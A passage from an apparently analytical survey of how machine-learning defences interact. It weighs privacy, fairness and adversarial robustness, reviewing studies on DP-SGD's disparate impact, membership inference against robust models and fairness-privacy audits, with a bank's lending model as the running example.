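Choosing the dominant factor does not settle the matter either, because two of the six factors apply and their predictions conflict. Duddu and colleagues suggest choosing between them by type of attack, since most inference attacks rely on distinguishability, whereas evasion and poisoning rely on smoothness and distance. This gives the right answer here. But for fairness methods and membership inference, they treat distance as the dominant factor in their slides and correctly predict a higher risk. The two predictions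 are consistent if distance counts only when the defence and the risk do not share distinguishability as a factor. Two cases are too few to establish such a rule, especially when researchers already knew both answers.

The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Song and colleagues provided the evidence that adversarial training makes training records more distinguishable, and they also measured the increase in membership inference. These two findings are nearly the same observation, since membership inference works by distinguishing training records from other records. Someone who had not yet run the attack would have had much less reason to choose distinguishability as the dominant factor.

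The survey reports that the guideline agrees with known results "in most cases", but this is fairly weak support because the guideline's directions came from the same literature as those results. Also, when the active factors conflict, someone who already knows the result can choose the factor that fits it. A better test would be whether the guideline can predict results that nobody has measured.

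The attacker's knowledge can also reverse a correct prediction. The slides give three examples:

- Differential privacy should make distribution inference harder, and it does against an ordinary attacker. These attackers practise on shadow models, which they train to imitate the target. One who knows about the defence can train the shadow models with differential privacy too, and the risk then rises.
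- Fairness methods should make attribute inference harder. They do, unless the attacker knows which fairness method the developer used and adjusts the attack to it.
- Adversarial training should reduce problems over who owns a model. It does help against someone who falsely claims that another person's model is a copy of their own, but it makes a model easier to steal.

None of the eight factors describes the attacker, so a developer has to consider this separately.

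### Two tests on census data

Duddu and colleagues tested the guideline on two of the 14 unstudied pairs. They chose these two because they already had the code. Both experiments used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The first prediction was that fairness training would make data reconstruction attacks less effective. These attacks work better when groups are easier to distinguish, and fairness training makes groups harder to distinguish. The effect was expected only when records have few attributes, because reconstruction is already harder when they have many.

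The team trained an ordinary model and a fair one on 15,470 records with ten attributes each, using adversarial debiasing for the fair model. Debiasing greatly reduced the gaps between groups. The ordinary model predicted high income for the less favoured sex at 30% of the rate for the other sex, compared with 91% in the fair model. For race, the ratio rose from 47% to 94%. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%.

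The attacker saw only the model's output for a person and trained a second network to infer that person's attributes from it. The attacker was allowed to practise on the target model itself, to make the test demanding.

| Attributes | Reconstruction error, ordinary model | Reconstruction error, fair model | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 84.4% | 78.0% |
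| 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84.7% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 84.4% | 79.5% |

A higher error means a less successful attack. As predicted, fairness training protected the records when there were ten attributes, raising the error by several times the variation between runs, but made no real difference when there were 20 or 30.

The fair model's error is almost the same in every row, while the ordinary model's error rises with the number of attributes until it reaches the same level. Fairness training therefore improved privacy only where the ordinary model leaked information, but it lowered accuracy by four to six points in every case. Developers cannot count on fairness training to improve privacy as well, at least with records as detailed as most banks keep. The results also don't include how well an attacker would do by guessing typical values without seeing the model's output, so it is hard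 to say how much either model revealed.

The second experiment tested whether explanations help with distribution inference. The attacker tried to infer whether women made up half of the training data or some other share between 10% and 90%. The attacker trained shadow models on data with each share, collected their explanations, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With all three attribution methods, the attack beat guessing for most of the shares, and it did best at telling 50% from 10%.

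The guideline correctly predicted a higher risk, with distinguishability as the shared factor, but its reasoning was loose because it used that term in two senses. The evidence about explanations was that they differ between records inside and outside the training data. Distribution inference depends instead on whether explanations differ between models trained on different populations.

Duddu and colleagues compared the attack with guessing, but not with an attack that uses only the model's ordinary answers. The experiment therefore shows that explanations contain information about the training population, but not that releasing them increases the risk by revealing more than the answers already did. They state that they did not set out to improve on existing attacks.

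They also varied the number of attributes, keeping the most relevant ones each time, and concluded that more attributes make the attack less accurate. These are the accuracies for telling 50% women from 10%:

| Attributes | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81% | 79% | 65% |
| 25 | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| 35 | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| 42 | 70% | 74% | 74% |

The first three rows support that conclusion, but the fourth does not. It comes from a separate test of model size, and the number of parameters reported for that model matches a network with 42 inputs. With all 42 attributes, the attack did much better than with 35, and with SmoothGrad it did better than in any other row. Adding the seven least relevant attributes should not raise the Integrated Gradients attack from guesswork to 70%. The two tests may have differed in a way not mentioned in the survey, or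 which attributes are used may matter more than how many. The four results do not form a single trend, so until someone repeats the experiment, adding or removing attributes is not a reliable way to control this risk.

The results for model size are more consistent. As the network grew from about 5,800 parameters to 733,000, the attack's accuracy rose from 48–53% to 70–74%, depending on the method. All the networks had a test accuracy of about 82% and nearly perfect training accuracy, so a difference in overfitting cannot explain the rise. Duddu and colleagues attribute it to memorisation, which is plausible, but they did not measure memorisation in either census experiment.

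Both main predictions were therefore correct. This is encouraging, but each prediction had only two likely outcomes, so someone guessing at random would get both right one time in four.

### Where the framework stops

The framework's most important limitation, which Duddu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it rests on correlation and does not establish cause. A defence can correlate with a factor, and that factor with a risk, without the defence changing the risk. They suggest causal methods and a mathematical model of the interactions as future work.

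They also do not claim that their two causes are the only ones. Overfitting clearly helps membership inference, but it has no visible effect on attribute inference and, for reasons nobody has explained, seems to make distribution inference harder.

The guideline does not work for 11 of the pairs that researchers have already studied. Most of these involve poisoning, model theft or outlier removal, for which the survey lists only one or two factors, none of them active. Explanations and evasion have no factor in common. The other two gaps concern the effects of adversarial training and differential privacy on fairness. Their only relevant shared factor is the length of the tail, which is the number of rare classes, such as an uncommon type of clothing. A minority group may be spread across all the classes, so counting rare classes can fail to account for it. These two gaps are serious in practice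 because many developers need a model that is fair as well as private or robust.

The framework covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Text and image generators can memorise training records even when they barely overfit. Duddu and colleagues expect the number of records and the size of the model to matter for generators too, but did not test this.

The survey also proposes using the factors to limit side effects. A developer could add data, balance the classes, remove redundant attributes, adjust the training settings or prune the model. These are reasonable things to try, but the survey tested only the number of attributes and the size of the model.

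### Amulet: measuring instead of predicting

The two census experiments covered only a small part of the 56 pairs. To make further tests easier, Waheed and colleagues, who include the survey's three authors, built Amulet, an open-source Python package. It covers the survey's eight risks, with seven attacks, six defences and measures of the damage, and has optional support for language models. A developer can train a model with a defence against one risk, run the attack for a different risk on it, and compare the results with those for an undefended model. The team reviewed 11 earlier libraries and found none that supported this kind of test across different types of risk.

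In one of their baseline results, which fits the framework well, membership inference did not work against a model trained well on the full CelebA dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. To get results close to published ones, the team had to overfit a model on purpose, until it scored 94% on its training data and 77% on new data. A bank that reads about the attack's success in research papers should therefore check the gap between these two scores for its own model.

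The team then measured three interactions, starting with the effect of adversarial training on attribute inference, one of the 14 unstudied pairs. The survey had found two shared factors that both suggested a lower risk, but it said that a third, distinguishability between groups, would probably determine the result. On the census data, the attacker's accuracy rose slightly as adversarial training got stronger, from 59% to 61% for race and from 65% to 67% for sex. On photographs of public figures, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% and then fell to 68%, with an uncertainty of several points, and accuracy for sex hardly changed. Waheed and colleagues conclude that there is no significant effect, so a prediction based only on the two shared factors would have been wrong.

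In the second test, the team studied how adversarial training affects model extraction. They measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the stolen copy agrees with the original. On the photographs, fidelity rose from 88% with weak adversarial training to almost 100% with the strongest, and on the clothing images it rose from 92% to 96%. The team concludes that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy, perhaps because its answers become more predictable.

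That conclusion is shaky, because this test reports no fidelity for copies of undefended models. The third test, which used the same four datasets, reports 99% for the census data, 95% for the photographs, 93% for the clothing images and 87% for CIFAR-10. Compared with those figures, adversarial training made copying easier at most strengths on the clothing images, but harder or no easier at every strength on CIFAR-10. On the photographs it made copying easier only at the strongest setting, where the defended model's own accuracy had dropped from 83% to 66%. A model that poor may be giving the same answer for nearly everyone, which would make it easy to copy but of little value to a thief. The comparison is rough, since the two tests may have had different set-ups, but it gives no clear sign that adversarial training generally makes copying easier.

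In the third test, removing outliers had little effect on extraction. Deleting 40% of the records lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 71%, but fidelity fell only from 87% to 84%. Attackers could still copy the model, though the copy was worse. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team deleted the most or the least influential records, so this result may not apply to a filter that targets poisoned data.

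Waheed and colleagues conclude that the strength and direction of an interaction both vary greatly with the dataset, the model and the training settings, "making direct measurement essential". Aalto SSG is more optimistic about the framework, and suggests that knowing the factors behind interactions can let practitioners predict new ones without expensive experiments. The evidence so far favours measurement, but the factors still help practitioners decide what to measure first. For instance, a bank about to add adversarial training would know to run a membership inference attack before and after.

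Amulet does not yet support applying two training-time defences, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD, to the same model, so a bank that needs both would have to build its own experiment to test them together.

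## Can a model be both private and fair?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. A small group has few records, so a model has to learn more from each of them to serve that group well. This is the basic reason private training can be unfair. In experiments, the unfairness it adds ranges from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points.

### How DP-SGD can hurt a small group

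DP-SGD clips gradients, shortening the long ones, and adds noise. A model usually fits a small group less well because it was trained on fewer examples from that group. Its errors on the group are larger, so the gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more.

Suppose the bank's training program draws 100 loans at each step, 95 from a large group and 5 from a small one. For simplicity, assume that the gradients within each group all point the same way and that the two groups' gradients are perpendicular. The clipping limit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every direction.

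| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans drawn | 95 | 5 |
| Gradient length per loan | 2 | 10 |
| Total pull before clipping | 190 | 50 |
| Total pull after clipping | 95 | 5 |
| Pull divided by noise | 24 | 1.25 |

Clipping removes half of the large group's pull on the model and 90% of the small group's. The noise is the same for both groups, but in about one step in ten it outweighs the small group's remaining pull and moves the model the wrong way for that group. This almost never happens to the large group. The noise would average out over many steps, but each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the bank can't simply train for longer. Drawing more loans per step strengthens both groups' pulls relative to the noise, but it also uses more of the budget.

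Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first demonstrated this effect in neural networks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In their clearest test, on pictures of handwritten digits, they cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained with ε = 6.23. A batch of 256 pictures then contained only two or three eights.

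| Training | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (DP-SGD) | 77% |

Accuracy on twos, a common digit, fell only from 99% to 98%. Neither clipping nor noise did much damage alone. Without clipping, the gradients for eights were long enough to outweigh the noise, and without noise, the clipped gradients could still gradually change the model. With both, the gradients for eights still had a length of about 110 at the end of training, compared with 11 for common digits, so the model was far from having learned to recognize eights.

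A model can be unfair before anyone adds privacy, so it helps to measure the two effects separately. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues, the accuracy that group $k$ loses to privacy:

$$\pi_k\ =\ \mathrm{acc}(\omega^*;D_k)\ -\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}(\tilde\omega;D_k)\big]$$

Here $\omega^*$ is the ordinary model, $\tilde\omega$ the private one, $D_k$ the group's data, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the random noise. The loss is 20 points for eights and one point for twos, so privacy added 19 points of unfairness.

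Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. A model that judged gender from photographs, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on those in African-American English. Group size was not the only influence. In a test with animal photographs, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were fairly rare.

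### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues argued in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019) that the conflict is sometimes unavoidable. Their result concerns equal opportunity, the part of equalised odds that requires a model to accept qualified people from each group at the same rate. As *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) summarises it, no classifier can satisfy both differential privacy and equal opportunity and still be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

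Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof. Cummings and colleagues had constructed a case in which a classifier was supposed to be unfair, but Agarwal calculated that it accepted every qualified person in both groups. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem, which also covers approximate fairness and other measures, such as demographic parity. It relies on these assumptions:

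- The task has two possible answers and two groups.
- The training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy, meaning δ = 0, with any finite ε.
- Every classifier that the procedure could ever produce is at least approximately fair, however unlikely that classifier is.
- This holds for every possible population, including very strange ones.

Under these assumptions, the procedure can produce only constant classifiers. The proof has three steps:

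1. Suppose the procedure has some chance of producing classifier $h$ from one dataset. With δ = 0, it must also have some chance of producing $h$ from any neighbouring dataset, because a positive probability cannot be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero. A chain of neighbours connects any two datasets, so $h$ is possible on all of them.
2. Every possible output must be fair, so $h$ must be fair for every population.
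3. If $h$ is not constant, it rejects some type of person in one group and accepts some type in the other (or the reverse). Imagine a population in which nearly everyone in the first group is of the rejected type and would repay a loan, while nearly everyone in the second is of the accepted type and would default. Here $h$ rejects all the good borrowers in one group and accepts all those in the other, which is unfair by any reasonable measure. So $h$ must be constant.

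The theorem therefore still applies when only approximate fairness is required. Relaxing its other assumptions helps more. Cummings and colleagues gave an efficient private method that is approximately fair with high probability, though not with certainty. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski et al. (2019) allowed a small δ and designed two private methods for equalised odds. They found that the trade-offs can be milder if the model may use a person's group to make decisions, but anti-discrimination law may forbid a bank from doing that.

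DP-SGD also has a δ above zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. Fairness can make a model useless even without a privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, no classifier that satisfies exact equal opportunity is better than a constant one. In other settings, privacy can help achieve fairness. *Improving fairness and privacy in selection problems* shows that when applicants compete for a limited number of places, a differentially private way of making the final selection can satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, with a slight loss of accuracy.

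The theorem is correct, but it assumes much stricter conditions than a bank needs. A bank serves one population rather than every imaginable one, and it could accept a tiny chance of an unfair result. The bank needs to know how much unfairness the privacy protection is likely to add.

### A limit on the added unfairness

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, calculated an upper limit. They first proved that two models with similar parameters have similar fairness, unless many people are close to the decision boundary. They then limited how far the privacy noise can move the parameters. If a developer trains a model in the ordinary way and adds noise to the finished parameters, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

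$$\big|F_k(h^{\mathrm{priv}})-F_k(h^*)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\chi_k\,L\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{32\,p\,\log(1.25/\delta)\,\log(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon}$$

$F_k$ measures how the model treats group $k$ compared with everyone, and a value of zero is fair. $h^*$ is the ordinary model, $h^{\mathrm{priv}}$ is the private one, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of training records. $L$, $\Lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants that depend on the model and its loss. $\chi_k$ is larger when the model is less confident in its predictions for the people being compared. Doubling the number of records or the privacy budget halves the limit, while quadrupling the number of parameters doubles it. A similar formula holds for DP-SGD.

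Mangold and colleagues calculated a limit on how much private training can change a model's equal opportunity. At ε = 1, the limit, which holds with 99% probability, was 10.4 percentage points for a model trained on 182,339 records describing celebrity photographs and 0.17 points for one trained on about 1.5 million census records. The census data had eight times as many records, but the limit was 61 times lower, so the number of records cannot explain the whole difference. The census model also used fewer attributes, so it had fewer parameters. At ε = 1, they found the limit informative from about 100,000 records. The private models they trained changed less than the limit.

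This is reassuring for a bank that uses a simple scoring formula and has half a million loans. But the proof requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which regularised logistic regression has and neural networks generally lack. It also limits only the difference in fairness between the ordinary model and the private one, so if the ordinary model is unfair, the private one can be just as unfair.

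### Evidence from medical imaging

The best evidence that privacy need not make neural networks much less fair comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on 14 million public photographs of ordinary objects and trained it further on X-rays with DP-SGD. They used much larger batches than usual, tuned the noise carefully, averaged the parameters over training steps, and avoided a common network component that does not work with DP-SGD.

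They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. Guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 224,000 X-rays | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR, 377,000 X-rays | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

Berrada and colleagues then compared patients by combinations of age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs. The gaps between each group's AUC and the overall AUC were about the same with and without privacy. Results varied more for the smallest groups, and the researchers warn that a group may need some minimum size for its gap to stay the same. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients but ignores the threshold for a diagnosis, so a model can miss more illness in one group than in another with the same AUC.

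In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) first trained a network on public X-rays, then used 193,311 X-rays from a German hospital.

| Patients | Training images | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 7.89 | AUC, ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 89.7% | 87.4% | 83.1% |
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5% | 87.1% | 82.7% |
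| Women | 52,843 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.9% |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.3% |

Patients under 30 were by far the smallest age group, yet they lost the least from privacy. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29, but each figure is uncertain by about four points, which is more than either increase. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read because they tend to have fewer other illnesses and keep still for the image. Across the eight diagnoses, the loss from privacy was also correlated with how difficult the diagnosis already was (0.44) and barely correlated with the number of examples (0.06). Eight diagnoses are too few to be sure of either correlation.

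The privacy guarantee in this study covers each image rather than each patient, and patients had about four images on average. By the usual worst-case calculation, a patient with four images has a privacy budget four times the per-image ε of 7.89, and therefore much weaker protection.

The team also trained a model to find pancreatic cancer in CT scans, using only 975 training scans and no public data. At ε = 8, AUC was 99.3%, compared with 99.7% without privacy, and no age group was clearly worse off. At ε = 0.29, AUC fell to 86.8%, and the model was 9.5 points less accurate for the second-oldest quarter of patients, who had 228 training scans, than for the others. Without privacy, the difference was 0.3 points. The results at ε = 0.29 come from three training runs that varied considerably, but they fit the idea that small datasets and strong privacy are a bad combination.

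Other medical tasks lose much more accuracy. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a study of skin photographs in which accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

### Why the results differ

Pre-training on public data is part of the explanation, because it reduces the total accuracy loss and so leaves less loss to fall unevenly across groups. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 with large models and pre-training, about twice the best result cited earlier for ε = 8. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also pre-trained their face and animal models on public photographs, and their private models still did worse on small groups. Large batches don't fully explain the difference either, since Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used an average batch of only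 128 X-rays.

The number of records probably matters more. The groups that did badly in 2019 had 500 to about 1,100 examples, while the smallest age group in the German X-rays had over 4,000. The digit test was also unusually hard on its small group, because the model could learn what an eight looks like only from eights. A model depends less on a small group's own records when that group has more in common with the rest. For example, a hospital's model can learn the signs of pneumonia from older patients and apply much of that knowledge to younger ones.

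### Can fair training expose a small group?

Fairness methods can also reduce privacy. In *On the privacy risks of algorithmic fairness* (2021), Chang and Shokri used membership inference to test how group fairness affects privacy. According to Mangold and colleagues, they found that fair training can leak more about the disadvantaged group. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) attributes this to overfitting. To perform equally well on a small group, a model may have to fit its few records very closely, which makes them easier to recognise as training data.

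Some fairness constraints protect a different kind of private information. If a model satisfies demographic parity exactly, each group gets the favourable answer equally often, so an attacker who sees only a person's yes or no learns nothing from it about the person's group. This does not hide whether the person was in the training data. (Fair training can also hinder data reconstruction, as the census experiment showed.)

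*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed current study of whether a model can be both private and fair. It tested five fairness methods and three membership inference attacks on six real datasets, including credit and criminal justice records, and one synthetic dataset. It divided people by group and by true outcome, and repeated each test 20 times.

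The smallest subgroups were consistently the easiest to attack, with or without a fairness method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this by approximating a record's influence on the model's answer for that record as proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. Removing one borrower from a group of 50 takes away 2% of the data about the group, compared with 0.02% for a group of 5,000. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each group mainly from that group's records, so it probably overstates the difference when groups are similar.

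Fairness methods did not always increase privacy risk. A method that enforces fairness during training reduced it most for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks. Giving more weight to under-represented records often reduced the risk slightly. The results depended on the method, the model and the data, so they don't refute Chang and Shokri. Overall accuracy changed by one to three points, while accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33, so a bank that checks only the overall figure could miss a large effect.

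The audit also tested random forests trained with differential privacy. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, without any fairness method.

| Dataset (group) | Disadvantaged, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged, favourable outcome | Advantaged, favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
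| Criminal justice (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Health survey (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Synthetic | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

In the three real datasets, the loss of accuracy depended more on people's true outcome than on their group. The private models seem to have drifted towards predicting the unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone, which is correct for people whose true outcome is unfavourable and wrong for the rest. Such a model can score well on fairness because it performs poorly for both groups, and Suleymanov and colleagues warn that many apparent fairness gains under differential privacy came from this kind of general decline in performance.

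The harm to a minority is clearer in the synthetic data. The subgroup that lost 25.5 points of accuracy made up only about 50 of the 2,500 records. It was also the only one of the four subgroups still exposed to the attack. For the other three, privacy protection reduced the attack's success to roughly the level of guessing.

### What to expect for a given group and budget

No formula converts a group's size and a privacy budget into an expected loss for a neural network. The experiments give a rough guide.

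| Group's training records | Task | Privacy budget | Effect on the group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Digits | ε below 10 | The model could not learn the group | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| 228 | CT scans, an easy task | ε = 8 | No clear disadvantage | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| 228 | CT scans, an easy task | ε = 0.29 | Accuracy 9.5 points below other patients | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
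| 500 | Digits | ε = 6.23 | Lost 20 points, against 1 for a common digit | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| 4,279 | X-rays, with pre-training | ε = 7.89 | Lost 1.9 points of AUC, against 2.3 overall | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| 4,279 | X-rays, with pre-training | ε = 0.29 | Lost 5.2 points of AUC, against 6.6 overall | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |

With several thousand records per group, public pre-training and ε around 8, privacy will probably add little unfairness, perhaps a point or two. With a few hundred records, the result depends on how difficult the group's cases are, and ε below 1 is risky. With fewer than a hundred, the private model may learn very little about the group. In that case, the developer can collect more data, accept a weaker privacy guarantee, or rely on access controls instead. The choice is partly a value judgement, which Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025),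 in *FAIRPLAI*, would leave to people who can see the available trade-offs.

The audit's results suggest that the bank should count its records by outcome as well as by group. If it has 2,000 past borrowers from an ethnic minority and 4% of them defaulted, the model has only 80 examples of default in that group to learn from. The bank should then train the model several times with privacy protection and several times without, and compare the accuracy lost in each subgroup. It also needs enough test records in each one. With 50 test records and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, enough to hide most of the effects in the table.

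## Does robustness to attack cost privacy or fairness?

Common methods for making a model robust to attack often reduce privacy or fairness. Adversarial training usually makes it easier to tell whose records a model trained on, and it protects some classes of input much better than others. But a few robust models have avoided the loss of privacy, and for simple statistical estimates robustness and privacy are almost the same property. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because "robust" can mean resistant to evasion or to poisoning.

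### Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training gives training records more influence on the model, because the model also learns from slightly altered versions of them. It usually protects these records against attack much better than new ones, and this difference can reveal whose data was used in training. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) examined a robust CIFAR-10 model that correctly classified 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

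An attacker can use this gap by running an evasion attack on a candidate record and checking how confident the model remains in the correct label. High confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. Song and colleagues tested this attack and a simpler one that uses the unaltered record. Half of their candidates were training records, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the better attack for each model.

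| Data | Robustness gap between training and test data | Attack accuracy, ordinary model | Attack accuracy, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49 points | 57.4% | 75.7% |
| Clothing images | 29 points | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Faces (Yale) | 21 points | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Phone motion sensors | 19 points | 55.4% | 60.1% |

Models with stronger protection against evasion also leaked more private information. On CIFAR-10, the privacy attack was right 66.5% of the time when the developer trained the model against changes of up to 2/255, and 75.7% of the time when the limit was 8/255.

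Two results suggest that the conflict between robustness and privacy is avoidable. Three certified methods fitted the clothing images too poorly to memorise much, and membership inference against them was barely better than guessing. More usefully, Song and colleagues added a penalty that made a robust model's internal scores similar for clean and attacked images. On the clothing images, this raised accuracy under attack from 68% to 79% and lowered the accuracy of membership inference from 64.5% to 51.5%, below that for the ordinary model. However, accuracy on clean images was 87%, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. On the faces, the penalty helped less, and the robust model still leaked more than the ordinary one. Song and colleagues left open whether future defences must also trade privacy for robustness.

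Later work supports the main finding but limits its scope. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) analyzes a simple case with generated data. Robust training increased overfitting when the allowed changes to the inputs were small compared with the spacing of the classes, and reduced it when they were very large. More training data reduced the privacy leak in both cases.

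The attack accuracies also overstate what an attacker could learn in practice, because usually few of the candidates are in the training data. Suppose 1% of them are, and the attack correctly classifies 76% of members and 76% of non-members. Only about 3% of the people it flags as members would be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) makes a similar point about a leading attack, whose precision falls sharply on models trained to avoid overfitting. The paper did not focus on adversarial training, but its advice applies here too, so a bank should measure the leak at a realistic share of members.

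### Reconstructing faces

Robustness may also help attackers learn what people in the training data look like. In model inversion, an attacker with full access to a face recognition model uses an image generator to search for a face that the model confidently assigns to a particular person.

Ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. An evasion attack can easily change these patterns. Adversarial training makes the model rely more on visible features, such as the shape of a jaw. An attacker needs these same features to reconstruct a recognisable face.

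Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Across three defences against inversion, they could closely predict the share of recognisable reconstructions from the models' accuracy with and without an evasion attack (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). They then reversed adversarial training to make the model rely more on the faint patterns. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to evade.

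One of their experiments complicates the idea that memorisation drives privacy risks. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only learn them by rote. The network got 99.6% of these labels right, yet the attack failed to recover the faces. The network was still not private. It got almost none of the new images right, so anyone who knew the shuffled labels could identify training records by checking whether the network predicted them correctly. Memorisation may therefore matter much less for this kind of reconstruction than for membership inference.

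The link between robustness and reconstruction seemed to fail for newer defences until researchers adapted the attack. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, applied the earlier formula to 13 defences and training methods, and the fit fell to 0.32. They then adapted the attack, mostly by changing its loss and taking larger steps, and judged the results with a robust face classifier. With these changes, the fit rose to 0.74. One defence that had seemed to limit successful reconstructions to 10.5% allowed 69.2% under the adapted attack.

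These results are stronger evidence that hiding faces reduces robustness than that adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct. The adapted attack already recovered 97% of the identities in one dataset from an undefended model, which leaves little room for an increase. The attack also needs a model with a separate class for each person. Against a bank's model, which has only two classes, it could at most reveal a typical defaulter's recorded details.

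### Why adversarial training protects some classes less

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found differences between cats and cars in CIFAR-10. The dataset has equal numbers of each, so an imbalance in the data cannot explain the differences.

| Class | Error, ordinary model | Error, robust model | Error under attack, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
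| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The attack fooled the ordinary model on every image, so adversarial training helped all four classes. But the cat class lost the most accuracy on unattacked images and gained the least protection. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that ordinary models have gaps between classes and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

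Images of cats may also be more exposed to privacy attacks. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, Song and colleagues' best attack correctly judged whether an image was in the training set for 91% of cat images and 69% of car images (going by the dataset's standard class numbering). They did not report results by class for the ordinary model, so adversarial training may not account for all of this difference.

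Xu and colleagues explain the gap between classes with two bell curves, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a model classifies each case by comparing one number with a cut-off, and an attacker can shift any number by 0.5. The compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the spread-out class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the best cut-off for each goal, and the error rates follow from the curves.

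| Goal | Cut-off | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Robustness | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Equal errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The attack pushes cases from both classes towards the cut-off. Many cases in the compact class lie close together, so a cut-off near them would let the attacker flip many answers. The robust model moves the cut-off away from them, which causes more errors on the spread-out class, the class that already had more. A fair model has to move the cut-off the other way.

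This explains differences between classes, such as borrowers who repay and those who default. It explains less about differences between ethnic groups or between men and women, because each group has members in both classes. A bank would have to measure errors under attack separately for each group.

### Which remedies work

Xu and colleagues found that giving more weight in the loss to a class on which the model performs poorly reduces ordinary errors but does much less to reduce errors under attack. When they gave more weight to attacks on deer images, the model changed its answer on fewer attacked deer images but misclassified more unattacked ones.

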